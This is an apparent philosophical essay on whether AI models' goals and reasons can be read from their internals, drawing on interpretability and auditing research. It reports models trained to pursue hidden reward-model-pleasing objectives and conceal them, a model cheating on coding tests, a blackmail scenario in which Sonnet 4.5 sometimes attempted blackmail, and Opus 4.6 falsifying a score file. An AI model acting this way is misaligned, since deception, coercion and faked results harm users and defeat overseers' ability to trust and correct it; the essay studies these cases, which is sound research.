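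The researchers then tried to change the network's plan. They designed levels with a long route and a short one that the network would normally take. At squares on the short route, they added the direction in the activations that the probe had learned for "never". At the start of the long route, they added the direction for moving, or pushing a box, along it. They counted an intervention as successful if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the interventions with random directions of similar size.

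| Layer changed | Network's own path, learned directions | Network's own path, random directions | Box's path, learned directions | Box's path, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers marked only the first square of the long route, so the network had to work out the others. In the examples they decoded, the rest of the network's plan changed to fit the marked square. This is good evidence that the network uses the stored routes as plans.

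It isn't evidence of a stored goal, though, because the boxes still ended up on the targets. To find something like machine B's target, a researcher would need to make a small change that led the network to move boxes somewhere else, along routes it computed itself. The network may have no such state. The aim of getting boxes onto targets could belong to the whole process that produces the routes, as B's lasting goal of reaching the lamp arguably does.

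Language models can plan too. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used circuit tracing to study how a model writes rhyming couplets. Friedman and Duede explain in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (2026) that this method replaces parts of a model with components that are easier to interpret. Researchers train these components to reproduce the inputs and outputs of the originals. This is imitation training on a small scale, so the replacement may work differently from the original. Researchers can check for this by intervening on the original model.

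Anthropic researchers report an intervention of this kind in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the model's activations that makes it more likely to say that word, immediately or later. They averaged across a thousand prompts to exclude effects specific to one context. They could then see which words were most active at any point, or swap two words by exchanging the amounts of activation along their directions.

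Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the word "fight" was already active in the model, which then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead, so the swap changed the word before the rhyme as well as the rhyme.

A planned rhyme comes close to being a goal that lasts for one line, since the model seems to choose "morning" because it leads to "light". But the direction for "light" might make "morning" more likely only because the two words often occur together. Researchers could help separate these explanations by varying the planned word over many lines and checking whether the model finds a grammatical way to reach each one.

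The same paper shows that reading a state without intervening on it can be misleading. Some questions require an unspoken intermediate step, such as working out that the animal that spins webs is a spider before giving its number of legs. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the model's internal state changed its answer from 8 to 6. The researchers also built probes for such steps from average activations, and split each probe into a part that matched the word directions and a remainder. The matching part accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of a typical probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer to the expected one on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28 per cent, and on only 6 per cent when the researchers held the matching part fixed. Most of what a probe reads may therefore have little effect on the answer.

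### The hidden-objective audit

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to find it. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how Marks and colleagues trained their model to believe that reward models have certain biases, such as preferring recipes with chocolate and answers that recommend bottled water. They also trained it to satisfy these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

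*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Their methods included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. Training data is evidence of a model's history rather than its structure. An auditor who reads training documents about biased reward models can guess the objective without identifying any state in the model that represents it. The audit is therefore encouraging for developers who want to catch hidden objectives, but it is weak evidence that anyone can read an objective from a model's internal organisation.

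The Anthropic researchers later used their word directions on the same model. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" were among the 25 most active words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word was in the top 25 for a comparison model without the objective. This shows that information about the objective was present, but not that it influenced the answers, since a state can be readable without affecting anything, like part X after deep brain double-switching. The model might have come to associate itself with reward models just from training on text about them. A researcher could test whether the information has an influence by removing the two directions and checking whether the model stops putting chocolate in its recipes.

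Even that test might not distinguish one goal from a set of habits. A model with the single goal of pleasing reward models would exploit a new bias as soon as it learned about it, unlike a model with separate habits of adding chocolate and recommending bottled water.

Sheshadri and colleagues extended the audit to 56 models, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 hidden behaviours and trained four models to have each one, two on example conversations and two on documents that described the behaviour. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. The auditor, a language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about what was hidden.

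When the auditor could only converse with the models, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of its investigations. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without looking inside the models. It used another model to write many fragments of text, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models. For example, the auditor discovered one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone. It succeeded in 8 with a tool that breaks activations down into interpretable features, although two of the text-only tools led to success in 15. On models with the stronger training against confession, the internal tools made the auditor slightly less successful on average.

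These results are about finding hidden behaviours, not goals. One of the 14 behaviours was to become more cheerful as a conversation went on, which needn't serve any purpose. In another case, the researchers trained and measured what a model did. They describe the model as one that "secretly wants" users to become attached to it, but this description doesn't show that anything inside the model works like a want.

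Auditors may also fail to use evidence from inside a model. One model wrote programs that cheated by storing the answers to particular tests. The internal tool showed features related to the format of programming competitions, but the auditor responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

### Whether a stated reason is the operative reason

The simplest way to find out why a model did something is to ask it, or to read the reasoning it wrote beforehand. But a model that denies having a goal may only be saying what it has learned to say. Many of Sheshadri and colleagues' models readily described their hidden behaviours at first, but did so far less often after being trained not to confess, even though they still had the behaviours.

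A researcher can test whether a model's stated reason affects its action by changing the internal state that represents the reason and seeing whether the action changes. The Anthropic researchers did this with Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where the model has access to a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The model never attempted blackmail, and in 71 per cent of runs it wrote that the situation was a test.

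The researchers then removed the directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". With these removed, the model called the situation a test in only 3 per cent of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7 per cent). So recognising that it was in a test was part of what had kept it from blackmail. But it still declined in most of the other runs, often writing that blackmail was wrong.

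This resembles a pharmacist who would refuse a dose either because it was dangerous or because the drug was running out. The intervention shows that in most runs the model could decline without recognising the test, but not which reason led the unaltered model to decline in those runs. To find out how the two reasons combine, the researchers would also have to weaken whatever represents the wrongness of blackmail, both alone and together with the recognition of the test.

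Written reasoning can also leave out a reason. In this scenario, "fake" and "fictional" were active while the model was still reading the emails. For any one prompt, the activations at that stage are the same in every run, because the model hasn't yet randomly chosen any words. The model might therefore have recognised a test even in runs where its reasoning didn't mention one. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. The word "manipulation" was active as it typed the false numbers. Reading that activation alone doesn't prove that an intention to manipulate caused the edit.

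The causes of a report can differ from the causes of the behaviour it describes. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, but continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to do so. Before the swap, the word "Spanish" could be read from the activations in both tasks, but the model used that representation only to answer the question. Similarly, the pharmacist's model might sincerely report that it refused a dose because of the harm, even though a different mechanism produced the refusal.

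As in the Hugging Face investigation, written reasoning can count either as output or as an intermediate state. If it counts as output, an input-output functionalist can distinguish the program that checks for harm first from the one that checks the stock first, as long as each writes down its checks in order. If only the final answer counts as output, she has to ignore the difference.

Some evidence suggests that written reasoning affects what a model does next, as causal-role functionalism would require. When the Anthropic researchers suppressed the most active word directions throughout a band of layers, Sonnet 4.5 became much worse at solving mathematical problems directly, but it lost far less accuracy when it wrote out the steps. They suggest that the written steps carried out computation that the model would otherwise have done internally. In Arghal and colleagues' grids, the model's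 next step was almost certain by the time it finished reasoning.

That doesn't mean the text accurately describes the model's reasons. A person can talk herself into a decision with arguments that hide her original motive. To show that a particular sentence in the reasoning affected the action, a researcher would have to change the sentence and see whether the action changed too.

### Whether internals can reveal beliefs and desires

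The philosopher David Chalmers proposes that researchers try to describe models in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing that a dose is dangerous or wanting a patient to recover. He calls this propositional interpretability. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein develop a similar idea. On their account, a model has beliefs and desires if it has internal representations that carry the right information and dispose it to act in the right way. Friedman and Duede quote Goldstein and Levinstein's reason for optimism, which is that there is less behavioural evidence about language models than about people, but "we have perfect internal access" to the models.

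If a goal must dispose a system to act, many idle states don't count as goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a system with a desire is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy the desire if its beliefs were true. Arghal and colleagues try to check something like this by comparing the model's steps with the maps decoded from it. Bush and colleagues' interventions are a better check on how a plan produces action, but they don't test a desire.

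Friedman and Duede doubt that this approach will work if researchers start from the internals. As they describe it, researchers list the features of a belief or desire, then look for an internal state that has them. Under one proposed list for belief, the state should usually be accurate, fit with the system's other beliefs, occur across many topics, and guide behaviour.

Their first objection is that the results depend on which concepts researchers probe for. Studies of a network trained on the board game Othello got very different results depending on whether they classified features of the game by colour or by whose turn it was. A probe meant to detect true statements might instead be detecting statements that experts widely believe. The pharmacist's model presents the same difficulty. "This dose would harm the patient" and "the pharmacist would refuse this dose" are true of nearly all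 the same prescriptions, so a probe trained on one would probably do well on the other.

They also argue that probes can't distinguish believing something from merely accepting it. A pharmacist who doubts a guideline may accept it as a basis for her work. Her acceptance guides what she does, applies to many cases and fits with her other assumptions, as a belief would. But a belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while an acceptance can change with what is at stake. To tell them apart, an observer has to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see what effect each has.

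Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that language models have desires. Their account draws on a list of eight typical features of desire and requires a system to have enough of them. For example, a system that desires something tends to do whatever it believes will bring that thing about, to notice information about it, and to be pleased when it seems to be happening. Friedman and Duede use this account to make the case for studying behaviour. Researchers might look for signs of these features inside a model, or they might offer it different options and see what it chooses and what it attends to. Friedman and Duede write that if the behavioural approach turns out to be important, even perfect internal access may be neither necessary nor sufficient for finding out whether a model has desires.

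Friedman and Duede are right that interpretability tools aren't sufficient. Arghal and colleagues discovered their model's attraction to useless keys by watching its behaviour in grids designed for that purpose, and their probes didn't test for it. A causal role consists of what a state would do in many circumstances, so even a causal-role functionalist has to vary the circumstances. Friedman and Duede still want researchers to use interpretability tools, alongside demanding tests of behaviour in many contexts.

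Whether internal access is necessary is harder to settle. Varying only the context reveals more of a system's input-output profile. That is enough for an input-output functionalist, but it can't distinguish machine B from machine C. In practice, internal access also lets researchers make changes that are hard to make from outside. The Anthropic researchers weakened Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested while leaving the emails unchanged. More realistic emails might have had a similar effect, but they would also have changed many other things that the model could respond to.

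## Which view allows goals to be read from structure

A researcher who looks inside a model for a goal uses structure constitutively if she thinks that having a goal consists partly in having the right internal organisation. She uses it evidentially if she looks inside only to predict what the model would do on untested inputs. Causal-role functionalists can use structure in both ways, but input-output functionalists can use it only as evidence. This follows from how Block and Pelczar define the two views, although neither puts it in these terms.

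Suppose a corridor machine has given the right answer on the 20 of 25 inputs that a researcher has tested. She opens it, finds machine A's table, and sees that the other five entries are right too, so she now knows the machine's whole input-output profile. An input-output functionalist will conclude that the machine wants to reach the lamp, if machines this simple want anything. A causal-role functionalist will conclude that it doesn't, because it has 25 separate answers and no target. The table makes the machine easy to predict, since the researcher only has to read it.

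Pelczar's account of introspection is an example of the evidential use. He suggests that when you ask yourself whether you believe something, your brain checks the simplest and most accessible internal part whose state normally goes with that belief. This is easier than finding out how your motor neurons would respond to your sensory neurons, which is what Pelczar thinks the belief consists in. After deep brain double-switching, the check would give the wrong result, because part X would no longer affect those responses. A researcher who reads a state from a model's activations could be wrong in the same way. So an input-output functionalist has good reason to intervene on the state too and test whether it still affects what the model does.

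Other theories also treat structure only as evidence. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book about Block's work, Pautz and Stoljar say that Blockhead counts against any theory on which two subjects with the same behavioural dispositions have the same psychology. They include Daniel Dennett's and Donald Davidson's theories of belief and desire, which start from how we interpret behaviour. A co-author of the philosopher Harvey Lederman described a recent theory of this kind in a comment on *What does it mean to have a mind?*, a discussion of AI minds by the blogger pauldfr. On this theory, a system has beliefs and desires just in case the best account of its behaviour mentions them, even if it has no structured representations inside. The co-author compared this to tectonic plates, whose existence depends only on whether the best geological theory includes them.

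On goals, Block is closer to the causal-role functionalists than his attacks on functionalism suggest. According to Pautz and Stoljar, those attacks concern conscious experience. He accepts that the robot controlled by a vast number of people has beliefs and desires, because its states have the right functional properties.

The two views would still disagree about what a goal is even if networks always pursued outcomes by means of a stored target. A causal-role functionalist could argue that having the goal would then be having the target. Block makes a similar argument about intelligence in a footnote. He supposes that intelligence always accompanies the capacity to respond sensibly, because intelligence requires a certain cognitive structure and anything with that structure has the capacity. In that case, he says, we should identify intelligence with the structure and not with the capacity.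 But his argument assumes that intelligence requires the structure, which an input-output functionalist denies. She can accept that every network with a certain goal contains a target, and still say that the target is only the means by which networks come to have the goal.

### Properties and states

Pelczar's distinction between mental properties and mental states allows input-output functionalists, as well as causal-role functionalists, to claim to have found a desire inside a model. Wanting to protect patients is a property, which the pharmacist and a model might share. The corresponding state is whatever condition of her brain gives her this property, and a very different condition might give it to the model. In Pelczar's example, a robot controlled by an artificial neural network has the same input-output properties as your brain. If you believe that voles are mammals, so does the robot,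 even if the overall states of its network are very unlike those of your brain.

An input-output functionalist has to say that wanting something is an input-output property. But she can identify the state that has this property with the brain's whole functional state, including its wiring. She then agrees with causal-role functionalists about which states are desires but disagrees about what makes them desires. Similarly, a brass key and a plastic card can open the same hotel room. The key's teeth and the card's magnetic strip explain how each one works, but each is a key to the room because it opens the door.

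With this, the input-output functionalist concedes that desires can be inside a system and cause its actions, and that researchers can find and change them, but not that a different internal state means a different desire. If researchers found that the model's organisation was nothing like the pharmacist's, the input-output functionalist would have no reason to withdraw the claim that the model wants what the pharmacist wants, unless the difference led the functionalist to expect different outputs.

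The distinction also doesn't allow an input-output functionalist to call any useful variable a desire. Pelczar is talking about states of a whole brain. Machine B's target is a number from 1 to 5, and a number has no input-output profile. An input-output functionalist could say that B's desire to reach the lamp is the state of the whole machine, but not the target variable. Pelczar doesn't discuss parts this small, but the restriction follows from his view and is important for interpretability research, where researchers usually look for a goal in one direction or a few features of a model's activations.

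### Whether it is enough to exclude lookup tables

A middle position holds that a system has a person's goals if it has her input-output profile and doesn't produce it by certain excluded mechanisms, such as pure lookup. This might appeal to someone who is sure that Blockhead wants nothing but doesn't want to require every mind to be organised like ours. Block rejected a similar amendment to the definition of intelligence, which excluded methods whose search grows exponentially. He called it ad hoc because nobody can be sure that another counterexample won't require another exclusion.

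Machine C shows that his worry applies to goals too. C works out B's answers without a table, so the middle position attributes to it the goal of reaching the lamp, as input-output functionalism does. This attribution ignores C's matching rule and C's own target. Someone who thinks C's only goal is to match B would have to add another exclusion, perhaps of systems that choose their outputs by working out what another system would do. But that would exclude a trainee pharmacist who, because she wants to keep patients safe, asks herself what her supervisor would say.

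*Four Challenges to Functionalism*, by Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson, describes a larger version of Searle's Chinese room. Tex, who is in Dallas and knows no Chinese, follows a book of instructions for sending radio signals to a robot. The instructions are so detailed that the robot behaves exactly like a Cantonese-speaking woman. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson say that there is now a second person, Lin, made up of the book, the robot, the radio and parts of Tex's brain. Lin may believe that she is entering Kowloon even if Tex has never heard of it. They compare this to a Macintosh that runs Windows by imitating an Intel chip. The Macintosh's own operating system can't report which menus are open in Windows, although Windows can.

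If C is like this, it contains an imitation of B that heads for the lamp, and the rest of C only carries out what the imitation works out. On the middle position, we can't tell which of the two goals belongs to C, because C has only one profile and no lookup table. A causal-role functionalist can at least describe how the two goals are connected. The imitation controls C's steps only while the matching rule is in place, just as Lin can act only while Tex keeps following the book.

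Excluding lookup can also rule out too much. Pelczar imagines Blocky, whose brain is exactly like yours except that a workbook of spreadsheets replaces his visual cortex. Pelczar uses him in an argument about conscious experience, but Blocky is also a problem for the middle position. It would be strange to say that he wants nothing just because he sees by means of a table. If only pure lookup is excluded, however, engineers could replace one region of his brain after another with tables, and the middle position gives no way to tell when his desires would disappear. A causal-role functionalist can say that they disappear when the tables replace the parts in which his beliefs and desires combine to produce actions. The version of machine A whose table has a column for each lamp position raises a similar difficulty, because it works by pure lookup, yet an engineer can redirect it by fixing the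 column.

The middle position therefore doesn't allow goals to be read from structure. A researcher who accepts it could learn from a system's structure that it has no goals, but she would need the system's profile to find out which goals it has. If she tried to explain why lookup is excluded, she would probably point to the causal relations that a table lacks, and she would then be defending causal-role functionalism.

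### Verdicts on four cases

The table compares the three positions on systems that resemble, in different ways, an original system that has a goal. It uses Pelczar's version of input-output functionalism.

| Case | Input-output functionalism | Middle position | Causal-role functionalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same full profile, stored table | Same goal | No goal | No goal, unless part of the table works as a target |
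| Same full profile, different internal target | Same goal | Same goal, unless it works by pure lookup | Different goal, if the target has the causal role of a goal |
| Same tested outputs, different internals | Depends on the untested outputs | Depends on the untested outputs and on whether it works by pure lookup | Depends on whether the internal differences affect the relevant causal roles |
| Same internal target, outputs blocked or altered outside the system | Same goal | Same goal | Same goal |

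C is a doubtful example of a different internal target, because its target of cell 5 has no effect while the matching rule is in place. Models D and E are better examples, because they assign different weights to harm and use those weights in every decision, yet always give the same answers as each other.

The views agree about blocked outputs only if the blockage is outside the system. If an engineer disconnects B's wheels, B's answers still depend on its inputs as before. Suppose she instead cuts the connection between B's comparison and its output layer, so that B gives no answers. B still copies the lamp's position into its target, and the target would guide its steps again if she repaired the connection. A causal-role functionalist can therefore say B still has its goal but can't act on it. Pelczar would have to say B has lost the goal along with its profile. By the same reasoning, a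 person would lose all her desires if an injury cut the inputs to her motor neurons, but not if it cut their outputs.

Pelczar doesn't discuss injuries of this kind. He could reply, as he does about Nestor, that the part of the brain behind the cut is a smaller system that has its own outputs and keeps her desires. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the answer depend on where we draw the system's boundary. The same question arises when a developer adds a filter that replaces some of a language model's answers, because the filter changes the outputs of the combined system but not those of the model.

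### What it would take to share the pharmacist's goal

Imitation training gives a model the pharmacist's answers to the sampled prescriptions. To say that the model shares her goal, we must first know that she refuses dangerous doses to protect patients and not, for example, to keep her licence, and we cannot learn that by inspecting the model.

An input-output functionalist must then establish:

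- which system to compare with her, and which of its inputs and outputs correspond to hers;
- that this system would respond sufficiently like her on untested inputs, especially those that separate protecting patients from other goals, such as cases where refusing a large dose would do more harm than giving it.

The choice of system is not obvious. Lederman's co-author argues in the comment on pauldfr's post that each conversation with a language model is roughly its own agent, with its own beliefs and desires. If so, the model might share the pharmacist's goal in one conversation but not in another.

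A causal-role functionalist must establish:

- how closely the model's internal organisation has to match the pharmacist's;
- that some state of the model has the causal role of wanting patients to be safe, so that it leads to different actions when it combines with different beliefs about the dose;
- that this state concerns patients, and not just the pharmacist's answers.

For the last of these, causal-role functionalists can use Block's theory of representation. According to Pautz and Stoljar, Block thinks that what a state represents depends partly on its role inside the system and partly on its causal or informational relations to things outside it. A state that tracks patients' health and a state that tracks the pharmacist's approval could vary together on every prescription in the training data but differ in their relations to things outside the system.

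Neither view requires the goal to have originated in the model. Block says that a machine we built with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, just as our intelligence is our own even if our parents' efforts produced it. Similarly, a goal that a model acquired by imitating the pharmacist could be the model's own.

### What it would take to act for her reasons

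Suppose the pharmacist refuses a dose because it would harm the patient. To say that the model refuses for the same reason, an input-output functionalist must show that its answers depend on harm as hers do. For example, the model would have approved the dose if it had been safe, and would still refuse it if told that other pharmacists approved. But if the drug is also running out, and either harm or scarcity would have been enough for a refusal, the model's pattern of answers may not show which was the reason.

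Pelczar allows an input-output functionalist to borrow the causal-role account of inference. She might try to extend that account to reasons, using the distinction between properties and states, and say that the program that checks for harm first and the program that checks the stock first refuse because of different states. But refusing because of the harm looks like a mental property, and input-output functionalists hold that systems with the same profile have the same mental properties. She would have to deny that acting for a particular reason is a mental property, or make an exception to her view. Pelczar discusses inference but not operative reasons, so he doesn't say which he would choose.

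A causal-role functionalist must show that the model's representation of harm, together with something that plays the role of the pharmacist's desire, produced this particular refusal. It isn't enough to show that changing the represented harm changes the answer, because in a model that works like machine C, the represented harm leads to a prediction that the pharmacist will refuse, and the prediction leads to the refusal. pauldfr makes a related point about emotions. If a model is playing a role it represents with a certain concept, it isn't surprising that strengthening the concept strengthens the matching behaviour.

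A researcher could separate the two explanations by changing the harm and the prediction independently. The table shows how two simple hypothetical models respond to the same dangerous dose.

| Change made inside the model | Model that acts on the harm | Model that acts on its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harm changed to "none", prediction free to change | Approves | Approves |
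| Harm changed to "none", prediction held at "she will refuse" | Approves | Refuses |
| Harm unchanged, prediction changed to "she will approve" | Refuses | Approves |

In a real network, the researcher would also have to check that her changes affected only the harm and the prediction. If the model acted on its prediction, a causal-role functionalist who requires only everyday roles to match could still say that it shares the pharmacist's goal as a means to matching her answers, though it would not share her reason for having that goal.

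### Whether only behaviour matters in practice

A hospital manager deciding whether to install the model might say that none of this matters, because patients are safe if the model refuses every dangerous dose, whatever happens inside it. The philosopher Michael Dummett took a similar view of language. In a passage Block quotes, he wrote that a robot that behaved in the ways essential to a language speaker would deserve to be credited with the same implicit knowledge of meaning as a person, "even though their internal mechanisms were entirely different". Friedman and Duede similarly argue that scientists can address many urgent questions about language models, such as when to trust them, without deciding whether the models have mental states. They recommend observing what models do as the instructions, available tools and earlier conversation vary.

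The manager is right that choosing between two systems with matching complete profiles can't affect any patient, as long as nobody alters either system. But she will never see a complete profile, so she needs evidence about the untested prescriptions, and some of the best evidence may be inside the model. Friedman and Duede themselves give an example from neuroscience in which observing behaviour led to a discovery about internal mechanisms. Certain fish produce electric fields and adjust them to avoid interfering with one another. Scientists had studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that such broad signals are mainly communication, and that prey produce narrower ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

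The hospital may also retrain the model later or connect it to new equipment. Two models with the same profile could then behave differently, as B and C would if an engineer removed C's matching rule. The manager therefore has another reason to look inside the model. This doesn't support causal-role functionalism, because an input-output functionalist can also want to predict what the altered model will do.

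The two views differ in practice when people want something other than a prediction. One question Friedman and Duede list is what, if anything, we owe to language models. If it can be wrong to frustrate a system's desires, it matters whether a system that works by lookup has any, and further tests of its outputs can't settle that. A patient might also ask whether a model refused his prescription because the drug would have harmed him or because it was running out. Even when the model's outputs are compatible with both reasons, a causal-role functionalist can look for an answer inside the model.
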